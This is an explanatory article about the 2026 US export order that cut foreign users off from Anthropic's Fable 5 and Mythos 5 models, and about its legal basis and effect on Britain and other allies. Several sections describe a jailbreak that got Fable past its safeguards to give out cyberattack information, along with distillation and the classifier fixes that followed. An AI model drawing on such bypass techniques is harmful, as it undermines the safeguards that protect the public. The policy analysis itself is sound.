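# Competition between the United States, the United Kingdom and other states over access to frontier AI models

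## Frontier models and the ways access to them is controlled

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American companies make most of them, and people elsewhere use them mainly over the internet, on terms that the company sets and the American government can override. In 2026 the United States twice limited who abroad, including among its allies, could use or test the strongest models. Governments that buy access to these models have since had to consider what they would do if they lost it.

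The British government is one such buyer. On 14 May 2026 it launched GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot in its mobile app that uses official guidance to answer questions about tax, benefits, driving and similar matters. More than 7,800 people had already asked it over 15,000 questions during a quiet release that began in late March, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). The app had 563,000 registered users that month, according to Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026).

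The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a technical record of GOV.UK Chat in October 2025, while the chatbot was still in testing. The chatbot used Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from the San Francisco company Anthropic, which ran in Amazon's cloud data centres in Ireland. British civil servants wrote the software around the model and maintain the searchable index of guidance. Claude sorted each question, wrote the answer and checked it before the user saw it. A second model, from Amazon, converted text into numbers for the search. The next version still used Claude through Amazon, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), though its designers had made it possible to switch to new models.

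The service's computers are in Ireland and its user data is in a British account, but it cannot write answers without two American companies, Anthropic and Amazon. DSIT's record describes a "private instance" of Claude, which protects the data but does not give the government a copy of the model. If either company withdrew Claude, the British team would still have its index and code, but it would need another model to write the answers and would presumably have to repeat its accuracy and security tests.

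This dependence extends well beyond one chatbot. The Next Web (2026) reported that 95% of British central and local public bodies spent money on the largest cloud providers in 2023/24. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) called the government "worryingly comfortable" with its reliance on a few big suppliers. On 12 June, nine days after that report was published, Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling its two newest models for every customer because an American order had barred foreigners from using them. Its other models remained available. In July, the same committee concluded that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for such technology, as quoted in eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*.

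### Weights, hosted access and open weights

A government's power to cut off access to a model depends on who holds the model's weights. These are the values the model learned in training, billions of numbers or more, stored as a very large file. To run the model, a computer processes the user's text through a long series of multiplications and additions with the weights, which produces the next fragment of text, and then repeats the process for each further fragment. Training a frontier model is very expensive, but copying the file costs almost nothing. Anyone with a copy and enough specialised chips can run the model without its maker's permission, or train it further, perhaps to remove its safeguards.

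Under hosted access, the weights stay on computers that belong to the company that made the model or to a cloud provider. The customer sends text and gets text back. Because every request passes through those computers, the company can check who is asking, block some requests and keep records. Anthropic retained customers' data for 30 days on its Fable model to look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block. A company can also sell one model in two forms. Anthropic put Fable, which has strong safeguards, on general sale, but provides Mythos, which has fewer, only to vetted organisations.

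The same arrangement lets the company end the service at will. It can change its settings to refuse all requests for a particular model, and the change can take effect in minutes. Anthropic received the June order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time and announced the shutdown the same day. A government can therefore stop hosted access without finding the users, as long as it has power over the company that made the model or the one that runs it. In the case of GOV.UK Chat, the United States has power over both. Hosting the model in Ireland changes little. Amazon has to keep Claude's weights on its European machines to run the model there, but its British customer cannot copy them, and Amazon is still an American company.

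The makers of open-weight models, by contrast, publish the model files for anyone to download and run on their own machines. Lambert (2025), a data scientist at Britain's Department for Business and Trade, wrote about this option in *Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government*. A government cannot recall copies already downloaded abroad, but it can forbid a company in its territory to publish its next model, press a website to take the files down, or restrict sales of the chips that large models need.

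A downloaded model is permanent, but it does not improve unless its user improves it or its maker publishes a successor. The user also needs chips and engineers to run it. A user who rents the chips from an American cloud company again depends on an American supplier, though a replaceable one.

### Four kinds of access

A country can have access to a model under four arrangements, in which different parties control access. Press reports often treat these as one and say only that a country "has access".

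Most users have commercial access, which means they accept the company's terms and either pay or use a free version. Anthropic described Fable as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". A state with this kind of access, along with its companies and citizens, gets the ordinary economic benefit of the technology. However, they can use a model only after its maker has decided to sell it, and only with the public safeguards in place.

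Trusted partners are organisations cleared to use a model that its maker or a government withholds from the general public. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic limited an early version of Mythos to roughly 200 organisations, including the American government, after the model found thousands of software vulnerabilities. The restriction is meant to give defenders time to repair their systems before attackers get a similar tool. Anthropic chose those partners itself, but the Trump administration approved the partners for OpenAI's latest models in the summer of 2026. Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, summarising the Commons committee's July report, describes them as a small group of American companies and organisations.

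Pre-release testing lets a government body examine a model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before customers get it. The two most relevant bodies here are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US Commerce Department, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI is a government research organisation with over 100 technical staff and, by its own description, "priority access to top models". In the weeks before Fable's launch, Anthropic had the American government, AISI and private testers attack the model's safeguards. Testers learn early what a model can do, which helps a state plan its defences, but testing gives them no right to use the model in a hospital or a tax office.

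Employees have the closest access to a frontier model. They train it and use it months before outsiders do, and some handle its weights. Many are not American, and the June order covered them too, so a foreign engineer at Anthropic could no longer lawfully use a model they might have helped build.

Different people grant each kind of access for different reasons, so a state can have one kind and lack another. In the spring of 2026, Britain had both commercial access and pre-release testing. In September, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had not offered AISI its newer Mythos 5.1 (cited in Dacombe, 2026, *Britain can't ban its way to AI power*). That decision kept the model from AISI's testers but did not take any commercial model away from British customers. Conversely, a testing body can examine a model that its country's companies are not allowed to buy.

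Partners' access can differ within a single alliance, or between private and public bodies. *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI in the spotlight* (Rieger and Soltys, 2026) reports that Canada's government obtained Mythos in early June, less than two weeks before the order. After the order, two American companies, the industrial-security firm Dragos and the network-equipment maker Cisco, kept the early version of Mythos, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access. Constantin attributes the difference to the export rule, not the merits of the users. Employees' access gives their home governments nothing. A British citizen at an American laboratory may know a lot about an unreleased model but owe the company a duty of confidence.

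### Where the developers are

As of December 2026, the strongest models on public sale come from three companies headquartered in California, Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). The best open-weight models are Chinese, from laboratories such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and they trail the leading closed models by some months. Canada has Cohere and France has Mistral, but neither matches the American leaders.

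The companies' computers and staff are spread across more countries than their headquarters. Much of the computing is in the United States, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google also run models from data centres in Europe and Asia, as Amazon does for GOV.UK Chat. Google develops Gemini, its best model, through Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, so some of the people who build it work in Britain. DSIT's record lists a British company number for Anthropic. Britain therefore has some connection to the firms through their staff and offices, but the power to order a model switched off has so far rested with the US government.

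### The vocabulary of export control

The June order was an export control, a rule that forbids sending listed goods, software or knowledge to foreigners without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the American rules on civilian technology with military uses. Its *Part 730* introduces these rules, and four of their terms recur throughout the dispute.

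Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, an export includes any shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States "in any manner". An engineer in California who sends a file of controlled source code to a server in London has therefore exported it.

A licence is the government's written approval for a particular transaction. The University of Arkansas at Little Rock's glossary defines it as the document that authorises the recipient to export or carry out another regulated activity. An American manufacturer might need one before it ships a controlled chip to a buyer in Asia.

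A foreign person is anyone who is not an American citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected individual such as a refugee. The Bureau of Industry and Security treats "foreign national", the phrase in Anthropic's account of the June order, as a synonym. A British programmer in San Francisco is a foreign person if she is on a temporary work visa, but not if she has permanent residence. The term also includes foreign governments and companies organised abroad, so it covers AISI as an institution, regardless of its staff's nationalities.

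A deemed export is a release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. For example, an American who passes infrared camera technology to a Chinese national in the United States may need the same permission as for sending it to China, according to the New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export*. The rule does not cover object code, the compiled form of a program that a machine runs. Under a related rule, a British firm that holds controlled American technology may need an American licence to show it to an employee from a third country, as BIS's *Deemed exports* explains.

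### The positions in dispute

There are four main positions on how the United States and its allies should handle access to frontier models. Supporters of national control want Washington to decide who abroad may use the strongest models because, they argue, these models have military value. Supporters of sharing would give allied governments early access for testing and defence, while keeping the models from adversaries. Supporters of independent capability want states such as Britain to train or run strong models without needing anyone's permission, and accept the expense. Supporters of open sale think companies should be free to sell to foreign customers unless a published rule, applied by a known procedure, forbids it. Much of the disagreement is over three questions. The first is whether withholding a model keeps its abilities from adversaries or only delays them until other developers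 catch up. The second is whether companies with many foreign engineers can obey an order that restricts access by nationality without shutting the model down for everyone, as Anthropic did in June. The third is whether restriction makes allies more willing to follow American policy or gives them a reason to buy and build elsewhere.

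## The American order of June 2026 against foreign users

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026, and by Friday night no customer could use either. Both share the same underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for companies and agencies that use the model to find and fix software flaws. An earlier version, Mythos Preview, had been in restricted use since April. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had users in 15 countries.

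The American government had set its general policy on such releases a week earlier, in an executive order of 2 June that provided for testing the most advanced models before release. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, the scheme was voluntary and explicitly avoided a licensing regime, because David Sacks, President Trump's chief adviser on AI, thought licences would favour the biggest laboratories. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department required licences for two models from one company.

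### Amazon's warning and the Commerce Department's letter

The dispute began with a warning from Amazon, which owns part of Anthropic, sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service and also competes with it. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials that his researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that they had obtained information about cyberattacks that the model should have withheld. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for its view of the new model, and Amazon would say only that governments often consult it about security risks.

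The US National Security Agency reviewed Amazon's findings, and the administration judged the evidence sufficient, according to Digital Today. Three calls with about six senior officials followed Jassy's warning. The officials included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was narrow and not a serious threat, but Bessent told him he was making the wrong decision.

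The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. A senior White House official called the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to a Politico report quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Sacks wrote on X that the government had asked Amodei to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic told Nolan that officials gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had not previously told it of any threat to national security. Officials may have argued for hours and then set a short deadline, so the accounts are partly compatible. But they conflict on whether Anthropic knew that the government considered this a national security matter.

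Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic that Friday evening. Axios reported that it required a licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of Fable 5 or Mythos 5. A re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another. The requirement covered every location outside the United States and every foreign person inside it, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic would have to apply for individually validated licences, which the government approves case by case. It faced financial and civil penalties if it did not comply. The company complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Lawyers soon questioned whether export law applies to a model that customers use only over the internet.

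The order left American citizens free to use both models, but Anthropic shut them down for Americans too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

The research firm Gartner called this the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The United States had restricted exports of AI chips for years, but customers can keep using the chips they already have after a ban on further sales, whereas Fable's customers lost a working service within hours.

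Constantin reported that two early testers, Dragos and Cisco, kept Mythos Preview while another, ENISA, lost its access to Mythos. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement of 12 June, which named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and promised that access to all its other models would continue. If ENISA had been using the preview, Anthropic or the government must have applied the restriction more widely than the statement suggests. Excluding ENISA also worked against the programme's purpose, because a European agency that looks for software flaws protects systems that American companies use as well.

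### Britain's request and the G7 summit

Prime Minister Keir Starmer wanted an exemption for British nationals and companies that would cover both models. Downing Street officials spent the following weekend telephoning contacts across the American administration to ask for it, according to Ingham (2026) in *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump*. One person with knowledge of the talks told her there were "security issues to consider".

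The United States responded through unnamed sources in the press. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that a source close to Trump told the *Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of special treatment for Britain. On 16 June the *New York Post*, in a story reposted by Awesome Capital (2026), quoted an administration official who thought an exemption for any country, even a G7 ally, would be "completely illogical". The official also said the government was working with Anthropic to make the models safe for users worldwide. This view implies that a flaw in the safeguards is equally dangerous in every country, so the remedy is to repair the model. But the same reasoning applies to users in the United States, whom the order did not restrict.

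Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, complained that the cut-off had come "by a decision taken in another country". The immediate damage was probably small, because Fable had been on sale for three days, too short a time for a hospital to come to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models still worked. The greater concern was that the American government could cut off a model that British services had used for years.

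The order came three days before the G7 leaders met at Evian-les-Bains in France. At the opening dinner on Monday 15 June, representatives of several member countries proposed a "trusted partners" scheme to Lutnick. It would let approved countries or companies use the most advanced American models, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*. The representatives argued that allies with better models could build better defences against Chinese hackers. The talks were exploratory and produced no agreement. According to StratNews Global, a White House official told reporters that the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies", but did not mention any exemption.

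On the Wednesday the leaders had lunch with the heads of eleven technology companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman. French President Emmanuel Macron planned to press for European access at the lunch, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The lunch lasted more than two hours, but Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, said afterwards that the ban "wasn't addressed head-on", according to Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026). The participants discussed common standards for frontier models and how to keep those models from China. They planned a September meeting of ministers to work on the standards.

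Macron told reporters it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but criticised the order as a "strictly nationalist" reaction, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). He said he had forcefully urged the United States not to keep the best AI to itself. He also warned that American companies could lose value if access to their products was switched on and off.

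Trump and three of his cabinet secretaries discussed an American-led effort to coordinate global standards at the lunch, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). Altman asked for an international forum to set testing standards. Mensch was wary of both ideas because a country that writes and enforces the standards can use them to entrench its own companies abroad. Neither proposal would have restored anyone's access to Fable or Mythos, and the order was still in force when the summit ended.

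### How the controls ended

Anthropic and the administration had been negotiating since the day after the order. Officials from the two sides talked for several hours on Saturday 13 June, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Works to Strike Deal With White House on Mythos Ban*. The next day, about 80 cybersecurity executives and experts published an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, arguing that it had taken the best models away from defenders. By the end of the week Trump's view had softened. When an interviewer asked whether he saw Anthropic or Amodei as a threat to national security, he replied "not now, but a week ago, maybe", according to Axios (2026).

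The first relief came on 26 June and applied only to Americans. Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder who had recently led the negotiations, to revise the licence requirements (hashmag.gr, *Το Anthropic’s Mythos 5 επιστρέφει*). The letter allowed the company to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Lutnick had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place" (quoted in Zimmermann, 2026, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*). Fable remained off, with no date for its return. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable, so releasing it first makes sense only if the government was relying on knowing who the users were.

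The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The next day, Anthropic restored Fable to users worldwide through its own website and programming tools, and promised to return it to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as soon as it could. The general public had been without Fable for 19 days.

Anthropic's one technical change before the controls ended was to train a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. A classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. The company says the new one stops that technique in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also interrupts harmless programming work more often than before.

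In the same announcement, Anthropic made four commitments to the American government:

- It will give designated government bodies expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. They can test both the abilities and the safeguards before general release, with help from Anthropic's technical staff.
- It will investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, tell the relevant officials and share the new safeguards for independent testing. The government will also see its reports on attackers before publication.
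- It will set up teams to work on research priorities it shares with the government, and supply computing power for government tests.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary standard for security and evaluation across the industry.

Anthropic did not describe these four promises as conditions of the withdrawal. Some continue nearly two years of work with the government, and others were new proposals. They still give Washington much of what officials wanted in June, namely an earlier look at the model and prompt reports of its faults. All four were made to the United States, and none includes Britain's AISI, which had tested Fable's safeguards before launch.

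The company also began to draft a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. If the scale had existed on 11 June, Amodei and the officials might still have disagreed about Amazon's finding, but they would have had a shared test to settle the disagreement.

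Foreign members of Project Glasswing waited longer than the American institutions. On 30 June, Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the government to extend Mythos 5 to its other domestic and international partners. An update on 1 July announced that access to both models "is now restored", but gave no date for the foreign partners' return. They had been without Mythos 5 for at least 18 days, and the end of the legal controls did not automatically restore their access.

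### Competing explanations for the order

The jailbreak is the best-documented reason for the order. Anthropic has reviewed Amazon's report on it, and Sacks and Trump have both referred to the report in public. The dispute is over how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic says the technique led Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could use one. The company called this routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. It added that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic has described CAISI's view accurately, the department shut out every foreign user over safeguards that its own experts rated highly.

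An explanation based on the jailbreak also has to account for why the order distinguished users by nationality, since a fault in Fable's safeguards would help an American criminal as much as a foreign one. Officials may have used export controls because the executive order of 2 June gave them no power to stop a release. They may also have expected the company to withdraw the model completely, as it did.

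Suspicion of Chinese access would fit a nationality rule better, but the evidence for it is thin. On 13 June, Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited one unnamed person as saying that the government had acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos. He could not establish which group it was, how it had gained access or how the White House had found out. Nolan summarised the same outlet's reporting differently, writing that the group was suspected of having already used Amazon's jailbreak, which would concern Fable's safeguards and not the vetting of Mythos partners. Anthropic bars the use of its products from within China and told Semafor that the White House had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak and the controls. Officials may have had intelligence that they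 did not want to share with the company, but nothing on the public record confirms it.

One administration official gave Axios another reason for the ban, saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national-security systems, which might take a few weeks. Later reporting makes this more plausible. CNA's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that another American official disclosed on 24 June that Mythos had found the vulnerabilities within hours. If the government had just learned of them, it would have wanted time to fix them. The ban also lasted two and a half weeks, which matches the first official's estimate. However, Lutnick cited the state of Anthropic's safeguards as the reason for the relief of 26 June, and there is no public evidence that the government had finished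 its repairs by then.

Other observers suspected that the administration wanted to punish Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, and in the spring the Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who served briefly under Trump, who could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute and said that the matter should be easy to resolve. The evidence for a political motive is this history and the fact that the order named only one company. No official has confirmed such a motive, and the government withdrew the controls within three weeks, which suggests that it did not intend lasting harm. Bad relations could still have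 made officials less willing to believe Amodei when he told them that the jailbreak was minor.

These reasons are compatible. The official who spoke to Axios gave two of them, citing the jailbreak as the trigger and the repair of government systems as the reason to keep the model locked down. Together, these two explain most of the known events without relying on the Chinese connection.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

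The administration applied a milder form of the same policy to OpenAI, asking it in the same weeks to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to American partners that officials had approved. Albergotti and Smith noted that a new OpenAI model had a limited release on 26 June, the day Lutnick approved Mythos 5 for American institutions.

The biggest difference was timing. OpenAI held back a product that the public had never used, so no customer lost a working service, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw one already on sale. Anthropic also faced a licence requirement with penalties, while OpenAI received a request. A rule about foreign persons bars a company's foreign engineers from their own model, which a list of approved customers does not in itself do.

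The results were much the same for allied governments. At the end of June, selected American organisations could use both companies' newest restricted models, while OpenAI had left British and European bodies off its list and they were still waiting for Mythos 5. An American ally could lose access through a formal order or through a private understanding between a company and the White House, and in the second case it had no published decision to appeal against.

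OpenAI's treatment weakens the claim that the administration was simply singling out Anthropic. It fits what an official told Axios just after the June order, as Nolan reported. The official said that other models then on the market were below the level of ability that worried the government, and that any later model that passed it would have to go through the government before release. Anthropic did receive harsher treatment, which could reflect the administration's hostility or simply the order of events. By the official account, the government began with a request to Anthropic too, asking it to pause its release, and Anthropic refused.

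## How American export law applies to AI models

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners using Fable and Mythos, he relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main American law on exports of civilian items that also have military uses. BIS applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover physical goods, software and "technology". The act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, such as the design drawings for a machine tool. The main legal question about the June order is whether a company exports anything when a foreigner uses its model over the internet.

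### Exports, transfers and is-informed letters

Lutnick's letter covered several kinds of transaction, which HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026) matches to sections of the regulations. For example, if Anthropic sent a file of model weights from California to a data centre in Dublin, that would be an export. Sending the file on from Dublin to Frankfurt would be a re-export, and passing it to another company in Ireland would be an in-country transfer. Showing the weights to a British engineer in San Francisco would be a deemed export to Britain.

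BIS usually controls an item by publishing a rule that describes it and gives it a classification number, so that any exporter can look it up. It can act more quickly by sending an is-informed letter, which privately tells one company that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, with no public notice or comment. The Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). A typical letter names a buyer that officials suspect of links to weapons of mass destruction, and public restrictions often follow.

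Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that BIS can send such a letter without the agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which help to decide ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). BIS can also change a letter by sending another. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter of 26 June did this for Mythos 5, listing the cleared organisations in an annex. The letter also exempted the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic.

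The June letter cited two powers. The first, under the act, lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites an export control expert who said the department had never used this power before. The second, under the regulations, lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick applied these powers to every foreign person in the world and threatened violators with "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

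### What a foreign user's prompt exports

If a programmer in Manchester asks Fable to check some code for faults and the model replies from a computer in the United States, the weights do not move and she does not see them. Anthropic has exported something only if the law counts her use of the model, or the reply, as an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) therefore considers controls on weights, access and outputs separately.

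#### The weights

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. A control on weights would stop a company sending a copy abroad without a licence, and it would apply to foreign employees who handle them. It would not apply to the programmer in Manchester if the model she used ran in the United States. It could affect her indirectly if the company ran the model in Europe, as Amazon does for GOV.UK Chat, because someone would first have to send the weights there. The company could avoid that export by serving her from an American data centre.

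Lutnick's letter named the models and did not mention a separate control on their weights. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), if the models themselves are the controlled item, this would be the first time the department had treated a model, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The law firm notes that the regulations' definition of technology includes the word "models", but has done so since at least 1996. Under the act, technology must also be necessary for some other item, and the letter did not identify one.

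#### Access to the model

BIS's own guidance is the main obstacle to treating access to a model as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it advised that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown found all three opinions still on the BIS website in June 2026. On this view, the customer buys a service, like someone who pays for a translation without learning the language.

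The deemed-export rule, which covers foreigners inside the United States, raises a similar difficulty because it applies only when a company "releases" technology or source code to them. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access that reveals nothing about the underlying technology. A Fable user sees only the model's replies, so Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat an exchange with it as a release.

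The government could answer that the ability a powerful model gives its user may be as valuable as the knowledge behind it. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* describes this reasoning, which treats access to a model as analogous to controlled technical knowledge. The government could also point to distillation, in which a developer sends a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of extracting its models' abilities this way. If a rival can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough answers, access might amount to a slow release of the technology.

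The Harvard essay replies that a skilled engineer can sometimes recover an ordinary program's source code from its compiled object code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. Distillation also requires very large numbers of requests, so it is a reason to limit or monitor bulk use, but hardly a reason to require a licence for one programmer's question.

The pending Remote Access Security Act would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks that power now. The bill proves little by itself, because legislators sometimes write down a power that an agency already has to settle an argument, but it is consistent with the three advisory opinions.

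If access counts as an export, other companies besides Anthropic would need licences. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that firms that had built Fable into their own software might make a deemed export whenever a foreign employee used the model, even indirectly.

#### The model's outputs

The reply does cross the border, and the user plainly receives it. If it contains information necessary to develop or use an item the regulations control, such as software for cyberattacks, Anthropic has arguably exported technology. This theory avoids the question of whether access is a release, but it covers only replies that contain such information, so an explanation of British tax rules would not need a licence.

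To ban all foreign use on this basis, the government would have to argue that the ban was preventive. Rozenshtein argues that a blanket ban makes sense only if Anthropic's safeguards cannot be relied on to block the dangerous replies, so the dispute over Amazon's jailbreak also matters legally. If the bypass was as narrow as Anthropic said, the company could block the few dangerous replies and leave the rest of the service running. But Lutnick's letter did not mention outputs, and the Harvard essay adds that a reply the model has not yet written is only potential access.

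Under BIS's existing guidance, the legal case for the order was strongest for foreign staff who worked directly with the weights and weakest for ordinary customers, who made up nearly everyone the order affected.

Another American law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, does cover some remote services. It lets the president restrict a wide range of dealings with foreigners, and the Treasury has used it to stop American companies from providing certain cloud-based services to Russia. Lutnick did not cite this law. It also exempts trade in "informational materials", which might include a model's written answers.

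### The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025

The Biden administration had already tried to control models through a published rule on their weights. BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, and most companies had until 15 May to comply, according to Hogan Lovells (2025). The rule set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and created a new classification, 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced closed models.

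The rule gave easier terms to a group of allies. JD Supra lists 17 destinations besides the United States: Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. For some chip purchases, the buyer had to certify that it would not transfer the chips outside the group or rent out their computing power to customers elsewhere.

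BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* warned cloud companies about helping to train a controlled model for a customer headquartered outside the favoured group. If the customer then took the finished weights abroad without a licence, BIS would regard the cloud company as having aided the violation. The warning covered training and did not treat every query to a finished model as an export.

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, that it would rescind the rule. The Commerce Department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation". In practice the announcement meant that BIS would not enforce the rule, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains. BIS did not formally remove most of the rule, including the weights classification, until November 2026, so the regulations still contained an unenforced control on model weights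 when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Enforcing that control would have revived a policy his own department had condemned, and would not by itself have stopped foreigners from using Fable over the internet.

The two measures treated allies very differently. The 2025 rule gave Britain favoured status, but the June letter applied the same licence requirement to a British hospital as to a Chinese army laboratory.

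### Published weights

Neither measure covered open-weight models. The 2025 rule applied only to closed weights, and the regulations generally exclude software that its maker has published. The Harvard essay traces this exclusion to the principle of free access to information, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. The exclusion also has a practical basis, because a licence requirement cannot keep foreigners from getting a file that anyone can download.

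The essay suggests that Anthropic could have tried to use the same exclusion, because Fable was widely available. That argument looks weaker than it would for an open-weight model, because Fable's millions of users could not obtain a copy of it.

Because of the exclusion, a developer that publishes its weights avoids a licence requirement that could apply to a company that keeps its weights private and monitors every request. Yet a developer that publishes its weights gives up control over who uses the model and for what, so the law is most lenient where developers can do least to keep a dangerous ability from foreign intelligence agencies.

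### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's order of 2 June set up a voluntary process for models with advanced cybersecurity abilities. A group of agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA) had 60 days to design classified benchmarks, which are tests whose content and passing marks are secret. The head of the NSA would then decide, after consulting other officials, whether a model was a "covered frontier model" (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*).

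The developer of a covered model could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom officials and the developer would choose together. Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that developers might not know in advance whether their models met the secret threshold, and that foreign developers might hesitate to hand a model to an American intelligence agency.

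The order stated that it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Lutnick's letter ten days later did not strictly conflict with this, because the order only disclaimed new powers and he used powers that Congress had granted in 2018. His letter also required licences for exports, not releases, but this distinction made little difference to Anthropic, which had to withdraw the models completely. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticised the administration for bypassing its own process to use "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had".

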